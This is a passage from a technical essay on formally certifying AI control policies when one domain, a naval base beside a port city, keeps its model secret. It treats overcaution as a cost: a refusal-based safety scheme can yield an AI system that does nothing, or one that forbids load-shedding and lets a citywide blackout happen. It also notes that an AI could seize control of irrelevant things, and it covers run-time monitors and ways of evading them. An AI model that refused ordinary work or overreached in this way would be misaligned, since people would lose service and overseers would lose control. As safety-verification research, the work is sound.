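A declared interface rules out possibilities rather than averaging over them. Suppose the navy declares that the base will surge in at most one of the ten hours. That hour has a risk of up to 0.2 and the other nine have a risk of 0.001 each, so the worst-case risk over the ten hours is 1 − 0.8 × 0.999⁹, or 20.7%.

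A declaration such as "at most one surge" doesn't fit the basic recursion, which lets nature choose afresh at every step. The recursion relies on a condition called rectangularity, under which the choice of odds in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field with the same title as the earlier survey, describes the condition as merely requiring the set of possibilities to be a Cartesian product, meaning that every combination of the separate choices is allowed. "At most one surge" violates this condition because it rules out most combinations. Suilen and colleagues report that if the sets of odds are convex, meaning that they contain every mixture of their members, finding the worst-case value of even a fixed policy takes polynomial time with some form of rectangularity but is computationally hard without it.

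Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, found a way around this for limits on the number of bad events. They object that the ordinary worst case assumes everything goes wrong at once, which rarely happens. In their model, nature may depart from the normal odds at most D times. If nature has to pick the affected states in advance, the general problem is still hard. If nature can decide as events unfold, and the decision-maker sees each departure afterwards, they solve it by adding a counter to the state. With n hours left and d surges still allowed, the worst risk in the port city is

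rₙ₊₁(d) = max { 0.001 + 0.999 · rₙ(d), 0.2 + 0.8 · rₙ(d − 1) }.

Nature chooses either a normal hour or a surge, which lowers d. When d reaches 0, nature can choose only normal hours. The timing of the surge makes no difference in this example, but it would if the hospital were more vulnerable in the evening.

Mannor and colleagues also give a formula that might supply such a limit. If departures are independent and each is unlikely, a large number of them is very unlikely, and the formula gives a number that the total will almost certainly not exceed. That argument doesn't fit naval surges well, because a single exercise or alert could cause several. The limit therefore has to be one that the navy enforces, rather than a pattern in its past behaviour.

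A risk of 20.7% is still ten times too high. The navy can lower it further by giving notice before each surge. The AI system then pauses the bus chargers and other flexible demand for that hour, which cuts the hospital's risk from 0.2 to 0.005. The worst-case risk falls to 1 − 0.995 × 0.999⁹, or 1.4%, and the policy passes.

| What the shared model contains | Worst risk over ten hours | Result against the 2% limit |
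|---|---|---|
| No base at all (omission) | 1.0% | false pass |
| Base as an unrestricted black box | 89% | no certificate |
| At most one surge, no notice | 20.7% | no certificate |
| Any number of surges, notice before each | 4.9% | no certificate |
| At most one surge, with notice | 1.4% | pass |

Notice narrows the risk bounds far more than the limit on the number of surges does, but the policy needs both to pass. With notice, the policy would still pass if the navy had two surges (1.8%), but not three (2.2%).

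Without notice, the AI system could shed load in all ten hours. If shedding doesn't raise the risk in a normal hour, the bound with at most one surge is again no more than 1.4%, but the city's flexible demand goes unmet for ten hours instead of one. Giving notice reduces the navy's secrecy, because anyone who hears the notice learns that a surge is coming. The navy could hide its real surges among false notices without weakening the guarantee, since the declaration requires notice before every surge but allows notices that no surge follows.

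### If the declaration might be false

All this assumes that the declaration is true. Suppose that it is false with probability q, and that the base then behaves like an unrestricted black box. The overall bound is

(1 − q) × 1.4% + q × 89%.

This stays within the specification's 2% risk limit only if q is no more than about 0.7%, so the parties would have to be more than 99% sure that the navy's declaration is true. The 89% figure has little effect on the limit on q, which would fall only to 0.6% if a false declaration made disaster certain.

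It matters which part of the declaration might be false. If the navy always gives notice but may exceed its limit of one surge, the worst case is 4.9%, and q can be as high as 17%. If it never surges more than once but may fail to give notice, the pass holds only if notice fails in at most about 3% of cases. The parties should therefore put most of their effort into verifying the notice.

Nobody has a good way to estimate q, the probability that a state breaks its word, perhaps in an emergency. Past peacetime behaviour may be a poor guide to it. If two separate warnings, such as a call from the base and an early-warning sensor on the cable, each fail 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together only 0.25% of the time. That is well below the 3% that the policy can tolerate, but Dalrymple and colleagues allow this multiplication only when the failures are independent.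 If the navy controls both channels, one order could silence them together, and the rate at which both fail could be as high as 5%.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The port-city calculation is an example of a general method called assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli helped to establish in the 1980s. Engineers prove something about each component separately, on stated assumptions about its surroundings, and then combine the proofs. For two components M₁ and M₂, the simplest rule is:

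1. M₁ satisfies A in any surroundings.
2. Any system that contains M₂ and satisfies A also satisfies G.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G.

In the port city, M₁ is the naval base, A is its declared interface, M₂ is the city with its AI system, and G is the 2% limit. The rule suits secretive owners because the navy can establish the first line in private, from its own detailed model, and everyone else can check the second line knowing only what the base has declared. The first line is then the only part outsiders have to take on trust, unless they can check its proof without seeing the model.

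Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give the method a precise form that covers many kinds of systems. Each component has a state s. It receives an input i, moves to a new state u(s, i), and shows the outside world only an output v(s). Its owner names a set of safe states φ, an assumption α about inputs and a guarantee γ about outputs, and then proves two statements:

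- if s is safe and i meets the assumption, then u(s, i) is safe;
- if s is safe, then v(s) meets the guarantee.

To connect several components, the parties have to check that each component's assumption follows from all the components' guarantees and the assumption about the outside world. Owners can make the two statements and do this check without showing each other their components' internal states. Like "never" claims, Capucci and Myers' certificates carry over from a correctly simplified model to the detailed one, so the navy could do its private proof on a simplified model of the base. ARIA funded both authors. Their paper covers the underlying algebra and leaves practical tools to future work.

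### Promises that depend on each other

Two owners may each want to make their promise conditional on the other's, but such a pair of promises doesn't guarantee that either party does anything. Suppose the base's motors draw extra current when the voltage drops. The navy promises not to surge as long as the city keeps the voltage steady, and the city promises a steady voltage as long as the base doesn't surge. If the surge and the voltage drop happen together, neither promise is broken, because neither condition was met.

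One remedy is to order the promises in time. If both parties start in a safe state, and each one's next step depends only on what the other has already done, neither can be the first to fail. Capucci and Myers' version has this order built in, because a component's output depends on its current state and an input affects only the next state.

Another remedy is to start from an unconditional promise. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues proved a circular rule of this kind in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (2010). The city first proves a modest fact that holds whatever the base does, perhaps that the voltage never falls below a certain level. The navy uses that fact to prove its limit on surges. The city then uses the limit to prove that the hospital is safe enough. If neither owner can promise anything unconditionally, they cannot use this rule.

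### Assumptions that hold only with some probability

Kwiatkowska and colleagues' main contribution was to let both the assumption A and the guarantee G hold with a stated probability. Their statements have the form "if the whole system satisfies A with probability at least p, it satisfies G with probability at least p′". In their example, a controller should warn a device before sending it the shutdown signal, but fails to do so 20% of the time. The device always shuts down correctly after a warning, and does so 90% of the time without one. Assuming only that a warning comes first with probability at least 0.8, they prove that the device shuts down correctly with probability at least 0.98. No higher bound would be correct, because 20% of shutdowns come without warning and a tenth of those go wrong.

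The example resembles the notice before a surge, and it shows how brittle a certificate can be. If the warning comes first only 79% of the time, the assumption is false and the statement above guarantees nothing. But the real risk has barely changed, because a failure requires a missing warning and then a one-in-ten fault. The probability of avoiding a failure is still at least 0.979 with a 79% warning rate, and at least 0.95 with a 50% rate. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show how to calculate the whole trade-off curve between the assumption and the guarantee. A certificate that includes the curve still has some value when an owner falls slightly short of its declaration.

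They tested the method on two network protocols, limiting each run to 24 hours. The first protocol uses random coin flips to help several computers reach agreement. For one version with three computers, checking the full model took almost 22 hours, while checking the parts separately took just over six minutes and gave the same answer. For the largest version, which had more than two billion states, the full check ran out of memory, but the separate checks took under eight minutes.

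The separate checks gave a much looser bound for the second protocol, in which a new device picks an unused network address. With eight test messages, the probability of error is less than one in a billion according to the full model, but the separate checks could prove only that it was below about nine in a million, a bound nearly 10,000 times looser. Both bounds are sound, but a policy that passes with the tighter one could easily fail with the looser one. Declaring an interface can therefore raise the calculated risk even when every declaration is true, because the declaration leaves out details that would have helped the proof.

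### Combining intervals with declarations

A hidden domain would often need both tools, because its owner declares a range of odds and the other parties reason from that declaration. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, examine when such reasoning is valid. The standard rule holds for guarantees that something bad doesn't happen, provided that the sets of odds are convex and the choice of odds within them can depend on the whole history. They also find natural-looking declarations for which the rule fails.

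One such declaration is that a hidden component avoids harm with probability either 10% or 90%, and never in between. An owner might describe a domain this way if it has a "quiet" and a "busy" mode. In the counterexample, the other parties assume that the system as a whole avoids harm at least 40% of the time. If they study the hidden component alone, they conclude that it must be in the 90% mode, and they certify a figure of 80%. But the other component exposes the system to the danger only half the time. In the 10% mode, harm therefore occurs with probability 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. The system avoids harm 55% of the time, which satisfies the assumption but falls short of the certified 80%. Declaring the whole range from 10% to 90% makes the false proof fail, because the other parties can't rule out the values in between.

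A promise that the odds are unknown but constant is also hard to use. Suppose that harm requires two draws from the hidden component, the first with probability x and the second with probability 1 − x, where x is between 0.1 and 0.9. If x is the same both times, the risk is at most 25%. In another of Mertens and colleagues' examples, the second component has changed state between the draws, so the combined model treats them as two separate situations. It therefore allows x to be 0.9 in the first draw and 0.1 in the second, which raises the risk to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). To keep x constant, the parties have to put it into the model as a single unknown number that appears in both places. This is more accurate but much harder to compute. In the port city the distinction makes no difference, because the worst constant hourly risk is also the worst varying one.

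### Stability needs more than a limit

Some specifications require a system to settle after a disturbance. In a power supply, voltage and frequency must return to normal instead of swinging more and more widely. Engineers usually prove this stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to stored energy that falls whenever the system is undisturbed. If disturbances can raise this quantity only by an amount that depends on their size, small disturbances have small effects.

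Such proofs don't automatically combine. Suppose that x measures the swing in the city's supply and y the swing in the base's. Each dies away by itself but feeds into the other:

dx/dt = −x + c·y and dy/dt = −y + c·x.

The swings on both sides die away if c is 0.6 but grow without limit if c is 1.2, even though each side is stable when the other is at rest. Each owner could truthfully certify its own side as stable, and the two certificates would not reveal this instability.

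Capucci and Myers deal with the problem by attaching a measure of "slack" to each certificate. Let φ(x) be the stored energy in state x and α(a) the largest push from an input a. A component's certificate then has the form

rate of change of φ ≤ α(a) − (φ(x) − λ(φ(x))),

where λ is the slack that the proof has used up. The energy left after subtracting λ has to keep growing as φ grows, or nothing pulls the system back to rest. Every connection uses some slack, and the amounts add up. The proof for the whole system is valid only if enough remains at the end. An owner who wants others to rely on its stability therefore has to declare how strongly it damps disturbances and how strongly it passes them on, which tells outsiders more about its equipment than a limit in megawatts does. How grid operators cope with incomplete models of their neighbours is a separate, practical question.

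### Monitors at the connection

A run-time monitor is a device that checks the connection and raises an alarm when a declaration is broken. In the port city, it could be a meter on the cable that receives any notices and counts surges. It doesn't need to measure anything inside the base. To keep the navy's pattern of use private, it could discard its readings and report only whether a breach has occurred.

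A declaration that something will never happen is easy to monitor. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe each such property by its "bad prefixes", the finite sequences of events after which the property is broken whatever follows. The small automaton that recognises these sequences in the proof could also run inside the meter, so the monitor would check exactly what the certificate assumes. Other promises are harder to monitor. If the navy promises notice before 97% of surges, one surge without notice doesn't prove a breach, and with only a few surges a month it might take years to tell 97% from 90%. A promise that the base will eventually reduce its load has no bad prefixes, because the base could always reduce it later.

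The monitor also has to be able to recognise a surge. Mannor and colleagues' method has the same requirement, since their counter works only if the decision-maker learns of each departure from the normal odds. They say this is possible when an outside signal accompanies the event, as a visible storm does for a helicopter pilot, or when the event produces readings that would be very unlikely in normal conditions. A surge of 20 megawatts on a cable that normally varies by 2 would be an example of the second. An owner who wanted to cheat could raise the load slowly enough to look normal, so the declaration should set a limit on the load itself instead of using a loose word like "surge".

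A meter lowers the risk only if a breach triggers a response, which the parties can include in the certified policy. Suppose that after the first unannounced surge, the AI system sheds load for all the remaining hours. Even if the navy ignores its declaration, only one hour can now have a risk of 0.2, and the other nine have at most 0.005. The worst case falls from 89% to 23.5%. The probability q of a false declaration can then be as high as 2.7%, about four times the figure without a meter. The meter can't undo the first unannounced surge, which accounts for most of the remaining risk. Only equipment that acts before the load arrives, such as a circuit breaker, could prevent it.

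After a breach, the original certificate no longer supports any conclusion about the real city. Its logic is still correct, but it shows only what follows if the declaration is true. Suppose a silent surge comes in the sixth hour and the hospital keeps its power. If the AI system then returns to its ordinary schedule, the bound for the last four hours is 59%, because the other parties have no reason to rely on the rest of the declaration. If it sheds load, the bound is 2.0%.

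The fallback therefore needs its own certificate, based on assumptions that would still hold after the breach. In the port city, it relies on the physical limits of the cable and the city's ability to shed load, both of which the city can check for itself. If the fallback depended on the navy's promise, breaking that promise could invalidate both certificates. The parties also have to agree in advance how long the fallback lasts. A navy is most likely to exceed its limits in a crisis, when it has the least time to negotiate new ones, and the city might have to go without its buses until the crisis ends.

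## Which AI policies can no longer be certified

Declared limits were enough to certify the port city's charging policy because the city needed only a few facts about the naval base. Other policies need facts that no navy would disclose, or that nobody has. No published work appears to sort AI policies by whether they can still be certified when a domain is hidden. The six classes below are therefore inferred from the theory so far, and other people could reasonably classify the policies differently.

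Let H be the set of behaviours the hidden domain might show, given what its owner has declared. The parties can no longer certify a policy if its specification refers to something the shared model doesn't contain, or if some behaviour in H would make the policy violate its specification. They can still certify all other policies. Promises about secrecy can fail in a worse way, because the check may pass even when the promise is false.

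| What the policy does | Example | Missing fact | Least disclosure that restores a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts inside the hidden domain | isolates infected computers on the navy's own network | what each computer does and what happens when it goes offline | for outsiders, a visible gate on the network's traffic; for the network itself, the full model |
| Has effects that pass through it | reroutes telephone traffic on lines that the base also uses | how the base's power demand responds to a lost line | a limit on demand for interruptions up to a stated length |
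| Relies on it to respond | shuts a power line for repair, counting on the base's generators | whether the generators would start on request | a minimum output within a stated time, or a signal when there is none |
| Must keep the total risk of catastrophe below a limit | manages a port, provided that the risk of war this year stays below 0.1% | how likely the armed forces are to start a war anyway | none that is realistic; the parties have to limit added risk instead |
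| Must not shift the military balance | designs batteries that submarines could also use | what holds back each side's submarines now | that bottleneck, or a visible cap on military sales |
| Must not reveal secrets | sets bus-charging times that anyone can observe | whether the times depend on the fleet | a list of signals that depend on the fleet, so that the policy can ignore them |

### Acting inside a hidden domain, through it, or with its help

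The navy can certify its network defender in private, using its own full model. Outsiders can't check that proof, but they mostly care about what leaves the network. If all outgoing traffic passes through a gate on the civilian side, outsiders can certify the gate instead of the defender.

An AI system that picks targets for a missile battery is harder to certify because it is meant to have effects outside the base. Whether a strike hits a hospital depends on sensors, weapons and rules of engagement that the owner keeps secret. A gate that stopped every missile would make the policy certifiable, but the policy would then serve no purpose.

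Declarations work best for policies whose effects pass through the hidden domain. If the base is an unrestricted black box, a lost telephone line might set off a surge in demand of any size. The navy can promise, without explaining why the line matters, that the base's power draw will stay below 30 megawatts during any interruption shorter than 30 seconds. The city can then certify that the AI system keeps interruptions shorter than that. A rival learns only that something in the base uses the line.

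An upper limit does not help certify a policy that relies on the navy, because a base that never exceeds 30 megawatts may also never start its generators. Suppose the main supply has a 1% chance of failing during the repair, and the parties allow a 0.1% risk of the hospital losing power. Without a promise of help from the navy, the worst-case risk is 1%, so the policy cannot be certified. It can be certified only if the generators fail to start at most one time in ten *when the main supply has failed*. Good results in calm-weather tests would not establish this, because the storm that brings down the line may also keep the navy busy.

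The navy could disclose less by sending a signal on days when it can't help, so that the AI system postpones the repair. Decoy signals would work here too, but they would delay repairs.

### Limits on catastrophe and on shifts in the military balance

No policy can meet a limit on the total risk of war if the hidden forces could start a war by themselves. The worst case is then a war this year whatever the AI system does, so even an AI policy for setting bus timetables fails the check, as does one for controlling missiles. A government could declare that it will never attack first, but few rivals would accept a risk estimate of 0.1% based on that promise, and the government itself probably doesn't know the true risk. The parties can certify harmless policies only if they limit the risk that the AI system *adds*.

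Even with that change, promises about the military balance can't be certified, because the added effect depends on hidden facts. Suppose a new battery lets a submarine stay at sea 20% longer. A navy that is short of crews gains nothing, while a navy with crews to spare can mount up to 20% more patrols. Nobody can certify a promise to keep the shift in the balance below 5% until each navy reveals its bottleneck, and a navy would want to hide a shortage of crews. Selling the battery to both sides doesn't solve this, since it may benefit only one of them.

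The parties could instead certify something visible, such as a rule that no battery above a certain size goes to a military buyer. This would leave the balance itself uncertified, and the parties would have to agree on who counts as a military buyer.

### Promises about secrets

We can check the claim that the hospital never loses power by looking at each run of the system separately. Checking a promise not to reveal the fleet's position requires comparing runs, because an observer learns something only if nights with the fleet in port look different from other nights. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a property of the whole set of possible runs.

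They also show that checking such a promise on a sound over-approximation can pass a system that breaks it. Suppose a model may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule for choosing among them. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it meets a policy that they must not depend on the secret. Now suppose the real system always outputs the secret bit. The model allows everything this system does, so it is a sound over-approximation, but the system gives the secret away.

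Computer scientists call replacing a loose description with a more specific one "refinement". A claim that something bad never happens stays true after refinement, because removing possible runs can't create a bad one. But refinement can break secrecy, which can depend on the removed runs to give an observer other explanations for what happened. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) calls this problem the Refinement Paradox.

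In the port city, suppose the shared model allows bus charging to start at eight or at eleven, whether or not the fleet is in port. The real AI system reads the load on the cable and starts at eleven whenever the fleet is there. The model allows for everything the system does, so all the proofs about blackouts still hold. But anyone who watches the bus depot can tell when the fleet is in port. The decoy notices that could hide the navy's surges have a similar weakness, because they are optional. A navy that sent none would still be keeping its word, but it would reveal every surge.

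Clarkson and Schneider identify the hyperproperties that survive refinement as exactly the "subset-closed" ones, meaning that if a set of runs has the property, so does every subset. Generalized noninterference, a common definition of secrecy, is not subset-closed. It requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second, and refinement may remove the third. Observational determinism, another definition of secrecy, does survive refinement. It requires that any two runs that look alike to an observer at the start continue to look alike.

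The city could therefore promise that its charging times depend only on public data, such as the clock and the weather forecast. This promise still holds under over-approximation, but it conflicts with the policy that made the hospital safe. That policy sheds load when the navy gives notice of a surge, so it depends on the secret. The city can't both keep this promise and have an AI system that responds to the base, unless it can hide the charging from observers.

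The parties can check such a promise by comparing two copies of the model that have the same public data but different fleets, and proving that the charging times never differ. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this method works whenever a fixed number of finite runs can expose a violation. The method turns a claim about several runs into an ordinary "never" claim about several copies.

Morgan's repair tracks the values that an observer still considers possible for the secret. Refinement may enlarge this set but never shrink it. The repair has to assume a more capable observer, who remembers every intermediate value and sees which branch of the program ran, so writing the fleet's status to a visible log counts as a leak even if it is then erased. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) extends this repair from sequential programs to models of infrastructure that include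 human actors, which brings it closer to a shared world model.

*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes an existing stricter test for systems with many processes running at once. The test is sufficient when no step may reveal anything, but the paper gives a case where it accepts a refinement that compromises security. A city that depends on notices from its navy has to allow some information through. Formal languages can express such exceptions. One of them, HyperLTL, covers both the deliberate release of secrets and limits on how much leaks, according to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025). The harder task is to connect the proof to the real system when its owner will show only an abstraction.

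### Comparing an action with doing nothing

A limit on added risk also requires a comparison of two runs. Dalrymple's founding thesis for Safeguarded AI gives such a specification as an example:

E over ω [ someone is harmed in Model(AI controller, ω), and the same person is not harmed in Model(do nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴.

Here ω fixes everything unknown about the world, and E is the average over its possible values. The formula compares two runs of the model with the same ω, one in which the AI system acts and one in which it doesn't. It counts only harm that would not have happened without the AI system's actions, and the probability of such harm must stay below one in 10,000. Ammann's revised thesis still includes comparisons with doing nothing among the specifications the programme aims to support.

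Both runs must use the same ω. In the port city, the load without any charging is 80 megawatts for the city plus 2 to 30 for the base, or 82 to 110 in total. Suppose the AI system may not raise the load by more than 5 megawatts, and it corrects a spelling mistake in a timetable, which has no effect on the load. The load with the correction is also between 82 and 110 megawatts. If the parties calculate the two ranges separately and subtract them, the correction could have changed the load by anything from −28 to +28 megawatts, so it fails the 5-megawatt limit.

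Let f(a, h) be the load when the AI system takes action a and the hidden domain behaves in way h, with a = 0 for doing nothing. The two calculations are:

- separate ranges: max over h of f(a, h) − min over h of f(0, h);
- shared behaviour: max over h of [ f(a, h) − f(0, h) ].

With shared behaviour, the spelling correction adds exactly 0 megawatts. Charging a few buses at 4 megawatts adds exactly 4 megawatts, whereas separate ranges allow an increase of up to 32. These results require no promise from the navy, because the base's draw cancels out.

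The cancellation works for loads because they add up, but blackouts depend on a threshold. The substation trips above 120 megawatts, and the cable lets an unrestricted base draw up to 50. If the base draws 38, the total load is 118 without the AI system and 122 with its extra 4 megawatts of charging, so the hospital loses power only if the AI system acts. To rule this out, the city still needs a promise that the base will draw no more than 36. The comparison removes harm that the hidden domain would have caused anyway, but not harm that it and the AI system cause together.

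The calculation also fails if the owner reacts to the action. Suppose the AI system sends the buses to a depot beside the harbour. The navy mistakes this for the start of an evacuation and brings the base to full readiness, which raises the base's power draw from 2 megawatts to 30. The load is now 114 megawatts instead of 82, so the action has added 32 megawatts when the certificate allowed for 4.

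A sound comparison has to hold the base's *rule for reacting* fixed, rather than its behaviour. If the rule could be anything, the worst case for the charging is 32 megawatts again, and the comparison is no better than subtracting separate ranges. The comparison stays tight for actions that the base can't detect, because the rule then produces the same behaviour in both runs, and for actions that the owner has promised to ignore. A navy might promise, for example, that changes of less than 5 megawatts in the city's load will never affect its readiness. But armed forces exist partly to respond to what others do, so such promises are least likely to cover the events that could start a war.

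Dalrymple's formula can represent a hidden domain that reacts, because ω can specify a rule for reacting as well as a fixed behaviour. But the formula takes an average, which requires a probability for every unknown. If the probabilities for a hidden domain aren't known, the parties would have to use the worst case instead of the average.

They also have to agree on what "doing nothing" means. If an AI system already runs the grid, switching it off might cause a blackout, and almost any policy looks harmless compared with a blackout. A competent fallback controller would be a fairer baseline. The comparison also needs a fixed starting date. If it restarted every day, an AI system could add 4 megawatts each day and pass every check.

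Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems*, proposes a broader version that penalises plans for making the world diverge from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted. He recognises that this could encourage an AI system to seize control of irrelevant things to keep them on the expected course. He would therefore leave human decisions largely open in the model, so that not interfering becomes the best way to limit the worst divergence. The same reasoning should discourage an AI system from trying to manage a navy whose behaviour the model leaves open.

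One reader objected that Dalrymple had not defined divergence, and that an AI system can't achieve anything without side effects that spread unpredictably. Hidden domains make this objection stronger, because the parties have to list which differences count but can list only the ones they can observe.

### Harms as crossed boundaries

Policies can still be certified when the parties can state the harm in terms of something visible. One way to do this comes from the Open Agency Architecture, in which Dalrymple proposed describing most harms as violations of boundaries, as Kolly and Segerie explain. Mathematically, a boundary is a Markov blanket, a layer of variables through which all influence between an inside and an outside has to pass. A person's skin and senses are a rough example. Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines the boundaries of living systems as approximate, directed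 Markov blankets, where "directed" means that the definition distinguishes influence going in from influence coming out.

Specifications based on boundaries are attractive because one can limit what crosses a boundary without understanding what lies inside. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's example that nobody needs a theory of music to know that a listener's hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. Such specifications deliberately leave much out. They could forbid violence and pandemics, which cross a person's boundary, but cancer grows inside that boundary and would probably fall outside the AI system's remit.

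Dalrymple hopes that a short list of such rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. In *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality* (2023), a collection of his remarks, he calls this the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. It has two parts, and nobody has established either. The first is that people can find a set of understandable measurements, each at most zero, such that keeping them all near zero makes existential safety highly probable. The second is that keeping them near zero is feasible with high probability.

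Davidad's main concern is the boundaries of people. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he accepts that nations and institutions may have boundaries too, and that a full specification would also need to cover things like clean air and water. He also gives the example of a surgeon, whose knife crosses a patient's boundary with consent. An AI system that blocked every boundary crossing would therefore block an operation the patient had agreed to.

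In the port city, a boundary specification for the base might contain three rules:

- the voltage at the cable stays within 5% of normal;
- the AI system sends nothing to a listed range of network addresses;
- its vehicles stay out of a marked zone.

The city can prove all three without knowing anything about the base's interior, but the navy has to disclose where its boundary lies and what may safely reach it. An attacker could use the list of addresses as a list of targets, so the navy might pad it with addresses it doesn't use. Padding keeps the proof sound but prevents the AI system from contacting some harmless machines. An owner could also draw its boundary far too widely, and the other parties would have little basis to object.

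Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers without a world model can still verify relations between an AI system's inputs and outputs. A rule about commands, such as "Never send a command to breaker 7", is one such relation, so a proof that the system follows it remains valid whatever information the navy withholds. The proof does not establish that following the rule prevents harm.

No boundary around a real navy is exact, because prices, news and rumours cross it. Short tasks reduce that problem. With the same one-in-a-thousand chance of error each hour, the guarantee is 49% for a month-long task, 97.6% for a one-day task and 99.9% for a one-hour task. The architecture already favours small tasks, since in Kolly and Segerie's account a high-level policy might run for a week and the narrow systems it directs for a minute, each restricted to one part of the environment. Time limits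 help less when the hidden domain can react violently within seconds.

Reversibility helps too, but only if the equipment that reverses the action is visible. Blurred models don't preserve claims about what can happen, such as "The operators can undo this within an hour." The city can certify that it is able to disconnect its own chargers, but not that the navy will stand down after a false alarm.

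Dalrymple has suggested robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only from a fixed script. He thinks people can probably specify this task without leaving the robots unable to act. The robots' policy could still be certified beside a naval base if they stayed outside the marked zone and the panels had little effect on the grid.

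### The cost of refusing everything else

The simplest way to deal with the remaining policies is to add a training penalty for every action the model can't show to be safe. A reader of Kolly and Segerie's essay proposed such a penalty for unknown software flaws, expecting it to steer training towards simpler actions that are easier to verify. Dalrymple relies on a similar safeguard. In the discussion under his 2023 list, he says that if the bounds on a policy are too loose to justify confidence, the policy never leaves its secure environment and the result is "a flop rather than a foom", foom being slang for a runaway AI.

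The penalty works only if the model marks what it leaves out. Training searches for plans that score well, so if the model omits the naval base, a plan that harms the base loses no points. The search may settle on such plans because they face fewer constraints. If the model includes the base as a black box, the same plans lose points until someone can rule out the harm. A scheme that relies on refusal therefore can't also rely on omission, except where the omitted part is provably irrelevant.

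The AI becomes less useful as more owners hide their domains. Suppose, as an invented example, that twenty owners each hide a domain, and that a typical plan has a 10% chance of affecting each one in a way the model can't bound. If those chances are independent, only 12% of plans avoid all twenty. Hiding power, water and communications would rule out the most plans, because almost everything else depends on them. Dalrymple has said that his own approach is most likely to fail by producing an AI system that does nothing.

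Refusing to act can also be dangerous. Suppose a storm has overloaded the city's grid and the AI system can prevent a citywide blackout by disconnecting one district. If it can't rule out that the district contains a cable the base depends on, the rule forbids the action and the whole city loses power. Once an AI system controls something important, inaction is also a policy and needs its own certificate. Owners also gain bargaining power, because each can block a use of AI by withholding information.

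### Whether the exclusions defeat the purpose

A critic could object that the policies that can no longer be certified are the ones rivals fear most, so a certificate that covers bus chargers would do little to reassure a government worried about missiles. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about building AI agents that refuse to break designated treaties, lists restraints that states might want to agree on, including stopping AI agents from infiltrating key national networks, attacking critical infrastructure, driving escalation through the pre-emptive use of force, and supporting coups. Most of these actions take place inside hidden domains or depend on how hidden forces respond.

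Some of these fears are about whether an AI system crosses a boundary. The parties can certify that a civilian AI system never contacts a listed military network, even if they can't certify that the risk of war is low. They can't certify similar limits on a military system that its owner runs in secret. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that monitoring how states use their AI agents is likely to reveal sensitive information, and it proposes agents designed to obey treaties as a way to make commitments credible. Rivals would still need evidence that a state actually deploys the agents it promised.

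Civilian AI systems can accidentally cause blackouts, contaminate water or provoke a military response, so a narrower guarantee against any of these is still worth having, whatever armies do in private. It could also supply much of the economic return that, according to Dalrymple's founding thesis, would draw rivals to the safe route.

The reply is weaker for the final aim of that thesis, defending humanity against rogue AI systems. In the collected remarks on boundaries, Dalrymple imagines a "night watchman", a single powerful AI that guarantees everyone's basic security and prevents war. He thinks it would need to make credible threats of force. A night watchman would have to act inside hidden military domains and predict how armed forces would respond, while keeping the total risk of catastrophe low. Rivals could not certify it without disclosures that they have strong reasons to refuse.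 The exclusions therefore leave many civilian uses intact but remove the most ambitious reason for building the scheme.

Leaving out military domains also gives governments an incentive to relabel dangerous systems as military, because if only civilian systems need certificates, the relabeled ones can run without them. One safeguard would be to limit the hardware that goes into the hidden domain. In a 2023 list, Dalrymple called for worldwide limits on computing power, enforced by monitoring, because dangerous capabilities seem to depend on large amounts of hardware. Inspectors could count chips as they enter a military site without learning what the site does with them. But the limit would have to apply to armed forces as well as companies, and a chip count reveals something about military strength.

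## Checking a hidden domain without opening it

In the port city, the navy's promise to surge at most once in ten hours, with notice, cut the hospital's worst-case risk from 89% to 1.4%. The navy can prove from its own detailed model that the base keeps this promise. But the city can't read that proof without learning about the base, so it has no grounds to rely on the promise. Cryptography lets the navy prove a statement about its model to the city while keeping the model secret.

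### Sealed models and zero-knowledge proofs

The navy first commits to its model M by feeding M and a random number r into a public function and publishing the result, c = Com(M; r). The commitment must be *hiding*, so that nobody can work out M from c, and *binding*, so that the navy can't later find a different model that fits the same c. If the navy ever reveals M and r, anyone can recompute c and check that it matches.

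A zero-knowledge proof then convinces the city that the model in the envelope has some property. An honest navy can always complete the proof, a dishonest one has a negligible chance of proving something false, and the city learns nothing except that the statement is true. In this field, the "verifier" is the party being convinced, here the city. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) notes that the word means something else in ordinary formal verification.

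Suppose the navy wants to prove that the base's load never exceeds 30 megawatts, and its model contains three rules:

1. If the fleet is in port, the base's own generators are running.
2. If the generators are running, the load is at most 30.
3. If the fleet is away, the load is at most 30.

To prove that the load is at most 30, the navy adds the opposite, that the load is above 30, and looks for a contradiction. Rules 1 and 2 give "if the fleet is in port, the load is at most 30". With rule 3, this gives "the load is at most 30", which contradicts the added line. Each step combines two lines and drops a statement that appears in one and is negated in the other. Computer scientists call this resolution, and solvers find such proofs automatically.

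*Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check a refutation without seeing it. The method assigns a code number to each fact and to its opposite, and turns each line into a polynomial that equals zero at the line's codes. If "fleet away" has code 3 and "load at most 30" has code 8, the line "fleet away or load at most 30" becomes (X − 3)(X − 8). A valid resolution step corresponds to an equation between polynomials. The navy commits to the polynomials, the city picks a random value for X, and the protocol checks that the two sides of the equation agree at that value. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at 100 points at most, and the city picks from 2¹²⁸ points, so a false step has almost no chance of passing.

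### What the prototypes can prove
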